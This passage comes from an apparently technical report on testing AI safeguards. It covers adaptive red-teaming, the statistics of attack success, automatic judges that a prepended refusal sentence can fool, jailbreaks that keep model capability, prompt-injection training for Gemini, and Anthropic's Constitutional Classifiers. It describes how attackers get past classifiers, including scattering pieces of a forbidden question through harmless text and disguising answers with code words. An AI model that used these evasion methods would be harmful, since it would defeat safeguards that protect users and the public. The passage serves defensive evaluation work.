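Zou and colleagues then turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark. Ten tries per scenario were enough to break most models in nearly all scenarios, including two models that had not been in the competition. Jain and colleagues found much less transfer between models. When they replayed 62 successful sequences, the attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the same model but in only 12% on other models. The results may differ because the benchmark contains the best work of a large crowd and allows several tries. Replaying old attacks takes little effort and can expose a weak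 system, but a system that passes may still fail against an attack made for it.

### A procedure for the tester

The studies point to a fairly definite way of working, which suits both of the example products.

1. Define the breach so that a tester can check it. For the mail assistant this might be "the assistant sent mail to an address the owner had not approved". List several kinds of breach and report each separately, because an average can hide a serious weakness. In a larger rerun by Jain and colleagues, Opus gave away the password in 30 of 60 contests and never accepted the false review scores, while Gemini gave away the password in 3 and accepted the scores in 26.

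2. Test the product as customers will get it. In an open competition that Jain and colleagues ran, every team used the same model, but success rates against the teams' defences ranged from about 6% to 32%. In another of their experiments, letting the defending model remember earlier messages reduced successful attacks from 57% to 31%. A test of the bare model, or with the wrong kind of memory, can therefore mislead in either direction.

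3. Show the testers the design, including the standing instructions, the filters and any hidden checks. The rise from 76% to 95% against MELON gives some idea of what this is worth. Nasr and colleagues recommend that the defence's authors try to break it by hand first, since they are often best placed to know its weak points.

4. Give useful feedback. If the search learns only that an attempt failed, it can't tell a near miss from a hopeless idea and is reduced to guessing. Nasr and colleagues gave it the agent's output and a score from 1 to 10 from another model. If the real attacker would see less, run a second test with only what he would see, and report both.

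5. Use several attacking programs, and then people. In the main experiment of Jain and colleagues, Opus won 17% of its contests as the attacker and GPT-5.4 won 5%. Someone who had tested only with GPT-5.4 would have thought the same defences about three times as strong. Commercial models may also refuse to write certain attacks, which a human attacker will not.

6. Read the successes, and a sample of the failures. A program that searches for high scores will also find mistakes in the scoring. In the test of StruQ, the attacking model discovered that it could raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which had nothing to do with the defence. Automatic judges make mistakes too, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their successes by hand. Among the failures, look for attempts where the attacking model refused or the software crashed, because these are not victories for the defence.

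7. Decide before the test when it will end, and keep to that decision. A developer who can stop at any time will be tempted to stop when the numbers look good.

### The attacker with unlimited resources

The threat statement for the mail assistant describes a stranger with one week and $500. The assistant's developer could fairly object that reinforcement learning with a specially trained attacking model is irrelevant to that attacker.

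Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power. They say they wanted to know whether the defences work at all, and left open how much effort it takes to break them. Security researchers usually make this assumption so that the result reflects the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's limited resources. A defence may still rely on an attack requiring too much computation, as encryption does, but the amount required has to be beyond the reach of current technology. Nasr and colleagues don't accept a defence that a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break in 24 hours.

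The evolutionary search needed a median of 14 to 46 queries to find its first success against the defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting only the scenarios where it succeeded. On GPT-5 Mini, the medians ranged from 38 to 110. That is few queries for an attacker who owns a copy of the product. However, the search also saw the filters' confidence scores, which such an attacker might not see.

When a developer claims that a defence raises the resources an attack needs, I think reporting only that it was broken is not enough. The developer needs to know how many queries and how much money, skill and inside knowledge the break took, and whether the attacker in the threat statement would have had those resources. Nasr and colleagues leave this largely to future work. Testing with an attacker who has more help than the real one is still useful, because that attacker's failure is better evidence for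 the defence than a weaker attacker's failure.

### When to stop

When an attack program no longer finds anything new, it may only have reached the limits of its method, so a plateau is not enough reason to stop testing. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the evolutionary search usually made little progress after 100 to 200 queries, but people then broke every combination that it had failed on.

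A test with a fixed number of tries can understate how often attackers succeed. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the share of contests that the attackers had won rose from 0.3% after one round to 5.1% after five, 9.0% after ten and 11.4% after fifteen. The researchers stopped at fifteen because of their computing budget, while the share was still rising. A tester whose results are still rising at the last round should extend the test or report the final figure as a minimum.

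A better stopping rule uses the budget in the threat statement. One campaign is everything a single attacker can do with that budget, which for the mail assistant is a week's work and $500. The developer decides how many campaigns to run, and each continues until the budget is gone or a tester confirms a breach. If the developer repairs the defence after a breach, the count of campaigns restarts at zero and the testers look for new attacks, because the old ones have become a static test.

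Some simple statistics show how much such a test can establish. If $n$ independent campaigns all fail, a standard 95% upper limit for the share of similar campaigns that would succeed is

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

Jain and colleagues used this method for the attacker without a history. That attacker won none of 36 contests, which is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 9.6%. A developer would need 381 campaigns without a breach to bring this upper limit below 1%. Those campaigns would cost about $190,000 for the mail assistant, at $500 each, and $7.6 million for the chat service, whose attacker has three months and $20,000. Ten failed campaigns against the chat service would cost $200,000 and lower the limit only to 28%.

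Even these limits apply only to attackers who resemble the testers. A later attacker may have a better idea or a stronger model to help. Nasr and colleagues accept that no amount of testing can prove a defence robust, and say that in a good evaluation the testers try as hard as they can to break the defence and fail. Nobody has yet shown how much failed effort is enough to trust a defence. A developer can at least publish the number of campaigns, their budgets and the date, so that others can judge whether the attackers they worry about are stronger than the ones in the test.

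## Reading the results of a test

Testers might report an attack success rate of 1% for the chat service. Whether that is good news depends on how often an attacker can try, how the testers chose their attacks, how they decided that an answer was harmful, and whether the answer would have been useful.

### From one attempt to a hundred

If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

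$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $k = 100$, the probability of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. After 300 attempts it is 95%. The attacker in the chat service's threat statement can write simple programs and has three months, so if the formula applies, a 1% success rate per attempt gives almost no protection against him.

The formula often doesn't hold, because attempts are seldom independent. Suppose the testers tried 100 forbidden questions many times each, and one question always got an answer while the other 99 never did. The average rate is 1% per attempt, but somebody who needs the answer to one particular question has a 1% chance of getting it, however often they ask. Most real systems fall between this case and one where every question is equally hard. Whenever some questions are harder than others, putting the average rate into the formula gives too high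 a result. It is safer to try every question many times and report the share answered after one, ten and a hundred attempts.

An attacker who learns can do much better than the formula predicts. In the control experiment by Jain and colleagues, only the attacker that could see its earlier attempts won any contests. A fixed $p$ can't describe that attacker, because its chance of success changes from one attempt to the next.

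Success rates per attempt also depend on what people do after they succeed. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, contestants attacked the same scenario with and without the PromptGuard filter. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the filter and 23.8% with it. Shorter attacks earned more points, so anyone who found a working attack had a reason to keep submitting trimmed versions, and each one that worked counted as another success. This probably explains the higher rate, rather than the filter making the agent easier to fool.

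### What zero successes can show

Now suppose that 300 randomly chosen attacks all fail. The true success rate could still be above zero, so the tester needs to know how high it could be before 300 failures in a row became surprising. Setting $(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$ gives $p \approx 0.01$. If more than 1% of such attacks worked, a clean run of 300 would happen less than 5% of the time. For any large number of trials $n$, the limit is roughly $3/n$. (The formula applied earlier to failed campaigns is slightly more cautious and gives 1.3%.)

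This limit covers only attacks drawn at random from the same collection. If the 300 attacks came from a list of old jailbreaks, the tester has learnt that very little on that list still works. The limit doesn't cover an adaptive attacker, who doesn't pick attacks at random from a list.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release from the research non-profit FAR.AI, gives a current example. FAR.AI combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and tested them on four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. On Grok 4.5, the random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks. The expert-guided attacks brought the total to 448, though there were half as many of them.

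FAR.AI found no successful attacks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A thousand failed attempts using random combinations of the techniques suggest that at most about 0.3% of such combinations would work. The results on Grok show how much better an expert can do than a random search, and the sample doesn't cover attackers with unpublished techniques.

### Who decides that an answer is harmful

A large test produces more answers than people can read, so testers usually have an automatic judge assess them. The judge may be a classifier trained for this purpose or an ordinary language model prompted to decide whether the answer complies with the harmful request. A judge's precision is the share of the answers it flags that really are harmful, and its recall is the share of the harmful answers that it flags.

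Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 answers. The people considered about 270 of the answers harmful, a success rate of 45%. The table's third column gives the success rate each judge would have reported for the same answers, calculated from Gao's figures. For the last column, Gao took harmful answers that the judge had flagged correctly, added a one-sentence refusal to the start of each, and counted how often the verdict changed to harmless.

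| Judge | Precision / recall | Success rate it would report | Verdicts changed by a refusal sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 / 0.97 | 53% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 / 0.65 | 36% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 / 0.17 | 8% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 / 0.06 | 3% | 88% |

The three general-purpose judges were small open models, and Gao used only one wording of the judging prompt, so larger models with better prompts may do well. With access to the classifier's weights, Gao found short strings of tokens that changed 21 of 30 confident verdicts to harmless. Two people checked 80 of the answers whose verdicts had changed, and all 80 were still harmful. In two cases, the refusal sentence had also fooled one of the checkers.

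A tester who knows a judge's precision and recall can correct the reported rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

Gao recommends multiplying only by precision, which is good enough for a judge that misses almost nothing. Doing so would barely change the 8% from Qwen2.5-7B.

Precision also depends on how many of the answers are harmful. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless answers. If a strong defence let through only 20 harmful answers in 1,000, the same error rate would add about 156 false successes, and the reported attack success rate would be nearly 18% instead of 2%. Plain refusals are easy to judge, so the real error would probably be smaller. But a tester has to measure the judge's precision on answers from the system under test rather than take it from another paper.

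Attacks can also make answers harder to judge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran five kinds of attack on four open models and had people label 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The people agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. The researchers then tried four other judges on a subset in which half the answers were harmful, and these did little better than guessing. Averaging the judges' scores didn't help, and for some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label. The judges would look better on a full test, because this sample left out every answer the first judge had passed as safe, including most plain refusals.

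The worst distortion affected Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a question and keeps the most harmful-looking answer. The repeated-attempts formula also applies to the judge's mistakes, so a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one false success in 1,000 harmless answers. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before correction for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards.

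Newer models also make errors as judges. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) reports that GPT-5 overstated an attack's success by 25 percentage points compared with human raters, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 15, though on only 20 answers. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of attacks on automatic judges, the prompt template alone can change a judge's resistance to manipulation by up to 40 points.

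When Nasr and colleagues attacked RPO and Circuit Breakers, they risked training their attacking model to fool the HarmBench classifier, because the classifier's output was part of the score the model learnt from. It was therefore essential that they checked every success by hand. For the mail assistant, a program can check whether a forbidden e-mail was sent. Even that kind of check sometimes failed in Nasr and colleagues' competition, and people had to decide the appeals.

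### Whether the answer helps

Schwinn and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would have failed in practice. A would-be weapons maker, however, needs instructions that work. Many researchers have hoped that jailbreaks reduce a model's abilities, an effect known as the jailbreak tax. A model that has to decode a cipher or play a part in a story may have less capacity left to work out the chemistry of a weapon.

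The early evidence seemed to support this. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks on versions of Llama 3.1 and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The loss ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, and was largest for attacks in which another language model rewrites the question.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, repeated the measurement at Anthropic on stronger models. They collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from outside experts who had attacked Anthropic's own safeguards, and 19 of these used ciphers. They applied each one to harmless multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks, mostly on biology. They also tried ten ways of asking for the answer, such as telling the model to decode the text first, and kept the best score for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would. The loss is

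$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the jailbreak}}{\text{accuracy without it}}.$$

Averaged over all jailbreaks and benchmarks, the loss in accuracy was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort. The table shows accuracy without a jailbreak, then average accuracy with one.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
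| WMDP Bio (knowledge relevant to weapons) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

Most of Opus's remaining performance loss comes from CloningScenarios, where the questions are long and a cipher makes them much longer. The jailbroken Opus still beat Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five benchmarks, including CloningScenarios. An attacker may therefore do better with a jailbroken strong model than with ordinary access to a weaker one.

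An average over 28 jailbreaks also says little about the one that an attacker would choose. Simple ciphers such as Morse code cost the stronger models almost nothing, but they rarely got past Anthropic's classifiers. A scheme that hides letters in altered Fibonacci sequences got past them in 52 to 92% of cases, at the cost of about a third of the model's performance. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, in which a program searches by trial and error for a string to put in front of the question, got past them in 92 to 100% of cases and cost less than 5%. (These rates come from only 25 harmful prompts per model.)

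The study is limited to one company's models, and Zhu and colleagues assume that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Guessing also raises the scores of weak models, since random answers to four-choice questions average 25%. And answering multiple-choice questions is very different from working on a weapons project. In a preliminary test on longer biology tasks with tools, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% of its score under nine jailbreaks. The researchers had told the model to keep working in cipher, which it often failed to do, and a better attack might reduce the score less.

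Zhu and colleagues conclude that a safety case for a leading model shouldn't count on an attack greatly reducing the model's capability. That seems right for question answering, where the best attack reduces capability very little. On long tasks the loss may be real, but a developer who wants to rely on it in a safety case should measure it for the specific attack, model and task. The chat service's threat statement requires "detailed, correct answers", so its testers need someone who can judge whether an answer is correct.

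### Attacker effort

The threat statement also gives the attacker a budget, and testers can measure a defence in the same units. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has attacked leading models since 2024. In that year it repeated simple attacks five times on each of four models and got harmful answers in 90 to 100% of cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. (If tries were independent, a 37% chance on each would be enough to reach 90%.)

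By the end of 2025, the best safeguards took much more work to break. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on the second. AISI had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the information it extracted was nearly as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards.

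Progress in resisting attacks was very uneven. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, described in *State of Jailbreaks* a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours to break. In AISI's comparison, a model's score on a general capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. Davies and AISI attributed the improvement mainly to the effort companies had put into safeguards.

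In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. We can't compare this figure directly with the other two, because it concerns a different kind of harm and the article doesn't say whether the method was universal. The report does suggest that at least one company now has safeguards against more than biological misuse.

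Davies himself calls time "a pretty rough metric". Each figure comes from one team's search and depends partly on luck. The team has years of practice, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer. The expert needed only 10 minutes because they used an attack that somebody else had already published. A seven-hour attack will also become faster to carry out once it is public, so the figure measures how long the attack took to discover on a certain date, not how long later attackers will need. Attackers also improve, so a defence may have become stronger even if the time needed to break it stays the same.

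Counting human hours can also miss automated work. In February 2026 AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which produces universal jailbreaks automatically, so a report now needs to count queries and computing costs as well. FAR.AI reports effort in dollars: about $58 to find a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5, $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,200 on the two models where it found none. The attacker in the chat service's threat statement has $20,000, so a search that stopped at $14,200 couldn't support the promise made there, even if that attacker used the same methods.

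### False alarms

A defence can do well on all these measurements and still be a nuisance if most of the exchanges it flags are harmless. Suppose a service handles ten million exchanges, of which 100 are malicious, and its classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. The classifier will flag 95 malicious exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
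|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |

The classifier is accurate by most standards, but fewer than 2% of its flags are real attacks because harmless exchanges outnumber malicious ones by 100,000 to one. At five minutes per flag, people would need about 425 hours to review them all. To make half the flags real attacks, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate from one in 2,000 to about one in 105,000 without missing more attacks.

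If the system refuses flagged requests automatically, 5,000 people get a refusal they didn't deserve. That is only one exchange in 2,000, but the refusals won't be spread evenly. If 1% of the traffic is about biology and attracts all the false alarms, the service turns away one biology question in 20, and the nurses and students who use it will notice. A developer should therefore measure over-refusal on harmless questions that resemble forbidden ones, as well as on ordinary traffic. People who keep getting refusals may move to a service with weaker safeguards, which also reduces the filter's benefit to the public.

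Filters can keep agents from finishing ordinary tasks. When Nasr and colleagues added the Protect AI filter to an agent running on GPT-5 Mini, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 72% to 42%, with no gain in protection against their adaptive search. With PIGuard, which gave some protection, the share fell to 54%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their small benefits if tuned to an acceptable false positive rate. Developers who will have to ship a filter at a looser setting therefore can't rely on a success rate measured at a strict one.

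### What a credible report states

- The version of the system, the date, and the settings of every filter, which must be the same for the attack results and the false alarms.
- What counted as a breach, and how many forbidden questions or scenarios the testers used.
- What the attackers knew, what feedback they got, what tools and budget they had, and whether they adapted their attacks to this defence.
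- Success per attempt and per target, with the raw counts, after one attempt and after many.
- If nothing succeeded, the number of attempts, how the testers chose them, and the upper limit for attacks of that kind.
- The judge and its exact prompt, its precision and recall on a sample of this test's answers labelled by people, the success rate before and after correction, and the result of at least one attempt to fool the judge.
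- Who checked that the successful answers were correct, and how they compare with the same model's answers without safeguards.
- The hours, queries, money and skill that the first breach and the first universal jailbreak took, including any published attack that the testers started from. If they found none, the amount they had spent when they stopped.
- The false positive rate on ordinary traffic and on harmless questions close to the forbidden ones, and the number of people this would affect each day.

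## Hardening the model and screening its traffic

Once developers can measure how well a defence works, they can build one. Most start by training the model to resist attacks and putting classifiers around it to catch what the training misses.

### Why a fixed collection of attacks is not enough

The obvious way to train a model against attacks is to collect a few thousand of them, write down how the model should have responded to each, and train on the pairs. The model gets better at resisting those attacks and others that resemble them. What the developer really wants is more demanding:

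$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a \in A} \, \text{loss}(\theta, x, a)\Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an ordinary task, and $A$ for all the attacks someone could add to it. The loss is high when the model obeys the attack. The goal is to find weights that keep the average loss low even when every task comes with the worst possible attack.

A fixed collection of attacks replaces $A$ with a small sample found by attacking an older model. Training lowers the loss on that sample, but the model may only learn to notice accidental features, such as the phrase "ignore your previous instructions". The worst attack is then one that avoids the phrase. If the developer searches for new attacks after each round of training, the search finds attacks that still work against the current weights, and the next round can train on them. Guo and colleagues train against such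 an attacker, which takes much more computing time than training on a fixed collection.

Most of the evidence that this works better comes from image classifiers. Google DeepMind's work on Gemini doesn't compare the two methods directly, but it shows how badly a fixed collection can mislead a developer about a trained model.

### How Google DeepMind trained Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant much like our mail assistant. A user asks Gemini to summarise an e-mail or a calendar invitation in which an attacker has planted text. Earlier in the conversation, the user has shared a secret, such as a passport number. The attack succeeds if Gemini calls a tool that sends the secret to the attacker. The attacker knows neither the secret nor the conversation, so the success rate is the share of unseen test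 conversations in which his best planted text works.

Three programs wrote the planted texts:

- Actor-Critic has one model propose texts and another suggest improvements, based on the probability that Gemini will make the tool call the attacker wants.
- Beam Search starts with a blunt request and adds random tokens, keeping those that raise this probability.
- TAP, short for "tree of attacks with pruning", sees only Gemini's output. It scores each attempt by how many edits would turn that output into the desired tool call.

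In every scenario, at least one program found a text that worked against Gemini 2.0 with no defences in more than 70% of conversations. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce, so the stranger in the mail assistant's threat statement, who has $500, could afford one.

To train Gemini 2.5, the researchers wrote many varied conversations and ran the three programs on them. They gave the successful attacks to a fourth program as examples, and it produced thousands more. To get good responses to train on, they added a strong warning to the prompt for each attack and kept only the responses in which Gemini ignored the planted text and did what the user had asked. They also used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need example responses.

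The training data included the e-mail tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results show how well the training carried over to a new tool. The table gives success rates for attacks tailored to each model.

| Attack program | E-mail, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |

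The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Strings of random tokens almost stopped working, even with a tool that Gemini hadn't seen in this training. Attacks in ordinary language did much better, and TAP succeeded nearly as often as before with the calendar. Shi and colleagues think one reason is that Gemini 2.5 is the more capable model. In such tests since early 2024, they have sometimes found that a model that follows instructions better is also easier to attack.

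Before these tests, they had tried 1,799 prompts with attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. The prompts used five tools that were not in the training data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The scenarios differ from those in the table, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a developer who had stopped there would have thought the problem was mostly under control. Even the adaptive tests may overstate the model's robustness, because the same three programs produced both the training attacks and the test attacks, and nobody knows how much the training helps against other methods.

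Shi and colleagues saw no noticeable loss in performance on ordinary work from adversarial training, despite its reputation for causing one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on the LMArena leaderboard. But that leaderboard ranks chatbots by which answers people prefer, so it is weak evidence of whether an assistant will still follow an instruction in an e-mail when its owner wants it to.

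They also tested the trained model with a paragraph after the untrusted text instructing it not to reveal private information. This lowered TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. On Gemini 2.0, which had no such training, the paragraph alone lowered it to 10.8%, so most of the reduction came from the paragraph. However, the user in this test never wanted private information sent anywhere, whereas real users sometimes do, for example when the assistant books a flight. The paragraph's position also seems to matter, since a similar instruction placed before the untrusted text helped only slightly.

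### What current models withstand

AI companies release most major models with a system card, a document describing how they tested the model. Some cards now give the success rate of prompt injections by number of attempts. These rates have fallen quickly, at least for the best models.

In late 2025, a single strong attack from the security company Gray Swan worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Attacks succeeded within ten attempts in 33.6% of cases and within a hundred in 63%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would have worked 99% of the time, so some targets must have been much harder to break than others.

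Claude models later came close to a perfect score on Gray Swan's older benchmark. Anthropic, Gray Swan, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI then built a new one from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that work on many targets, as TechFeed reports. The table combines results from the new benchmark with results from Gray Swan's own tests, published in December 2026. Anthropic published the benchmark results in its card for Claude Opus 5, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes them. The figures from Gray Swan's own tests come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

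| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.2% | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0.5% | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | | 2.3% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | | 2.5% | Gray Swan |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | | 94.3% | Gray Swan |

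The two publishers may have used different attacks, so the gap between 2.0% and 2.3% isn't meaningful. The gap between 2% and 94% is large enough to matter, and a company that builds a mail assistant on an open-weight model should check which end of that range its model is near.

Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its *System Card* (2026), but Anthropic warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. The figure for OpenAI comes from a competitor and concerns a model OpenAI has since replaced. Gray Swan is more independent, but it also does private evaluations for AI companies. Gray Swan (2026) says it funds its own public tests, keeps full control of the findings and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy.

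A bigger limitation is that the 1,130 attacks are a fixed collection. Fifteen attempts means fifteen ready-made attacks, and nobody adjusts them to the model under test. Gemini 2.5 did well in a similar test but badly once attackers adapted. Some Claude models have also been tested against adaptive attacks, with less even results. VentureBeat reports that in coding tasks, Gray Swan's adaptive attack program succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts, and on 2.09% when Anthropic's additional safeguards were running.

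The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 web browser scenarios. That is a very good result, but with so few scenarios, the true success rate in similar ones could still be as high as about 2.3%.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on the kind of work the agent does. With Opus 4.6, an attacker who had 200 attempts never succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports, an attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the second figure only to 57.1%. The developer of the mail assistant therefore needs to test it with mail tools rather than rely on the system card's results for coding.

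Even a 0.2% success rate can mean many victims, because an attacker who doesn't care whose invoices he gets can send the same e-mail to 100,000 owners of the assistant. If the benchmark rate applied to that e-mail, he would get invoices from about 200 of them.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented classifiers are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which protect against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" describes in writing which content is forbidden and which is allowed. Language models use it to write many examples of both, and the classifiers learn from these.

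Anthropic introduced the first version of Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025. One classifier read the user's prompt, and another read the model's answer as it appeared. In about 3,700 hours of red-teaming, participants found one universal jailbreak. But the classifiers increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) says that the extra computation and refusals made the system hard to deploy.

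They also describe two ways that red-teamers later found around it. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through something harmless, such as a long computer program, and asks the model to put them together and answer. The classifier that checks the prompt detects only the program. In an obfuscation attack, the model answers in a disguised form, for example by calling the chemicals "food flavorings". The classifier that checks the answer can't recognize the disguise because it isn't given the prompt that explains it.

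These tricks made the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that someone could find a disguise that reduces capability less.

### The 2026 version, step by step

Their first change was to have one classifier judge the answer together with the prompt. This "exchange classifier" first reads the prompt alone, then checks the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes it, with the whole conversation in view. If the prompt says to call a reagent a flavouring, the classifier can interpret "flavouring" in the answer as the reagent. Using a larger classifier to read everything made the system about 50% more expensive to run.

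To reduce the compute needed, they put a lighter classifier in front. It reads all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to the better one, which decides whether to block. A false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computing time, so the first classifier can be weak and very cautious. In this version, it needed about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If running the second classifier on all the traffic took 100 units of compute, the two-stage system used about 33 on the first stage and 10 on the second, so most of the remaining compute went to the first stage.

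The last step was to replace that first stage with a linear probe. For every token, the main model computes long lists of numbers, its activations, on the way to predicting the next one. The probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds them up:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the activations at token $t$, and training sets the values of $W$ and $b$. A high score $z_t$ means the exchange is probably harmful. The main model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

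The probe has to decide while the answer is still being written, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Imagine two answers with the same harmless opening, only one of which goes on to explain how to make a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for the opening. The researchers made two changes to avoid this. They averaged the score over 16 tokens, giving $\bar z_t$, so that one odd word couldn't trigger a refusal. They also gave each position in the text a weight in training:

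$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s}}$$

If the averaged scores at three positions are −4, −4 and 3, the third position gets 99.8% of the weight. Training then hardly penalises the probe for treating the opening as harmless, but very heavily penalises a confident false alarm in a harmless answer.

In a static test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe alone missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly as few as a classifier that uses much more compute, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so the two together did better than either alone. In the final system, the probe forwards about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the decision depends on a combined score, $0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$.

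The researchers offered bounties of up to $35,000 for attacks on each version. They gave participants eight forbidden questions and counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
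|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the previous generation. Its 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in which it monitored traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. That rate includes everything the system would have blocked, including real attacks, so the false positive rate can't be higher. The fall from 0.38% is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers' own implementation of the previous generation refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

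### How strong the bounty results are

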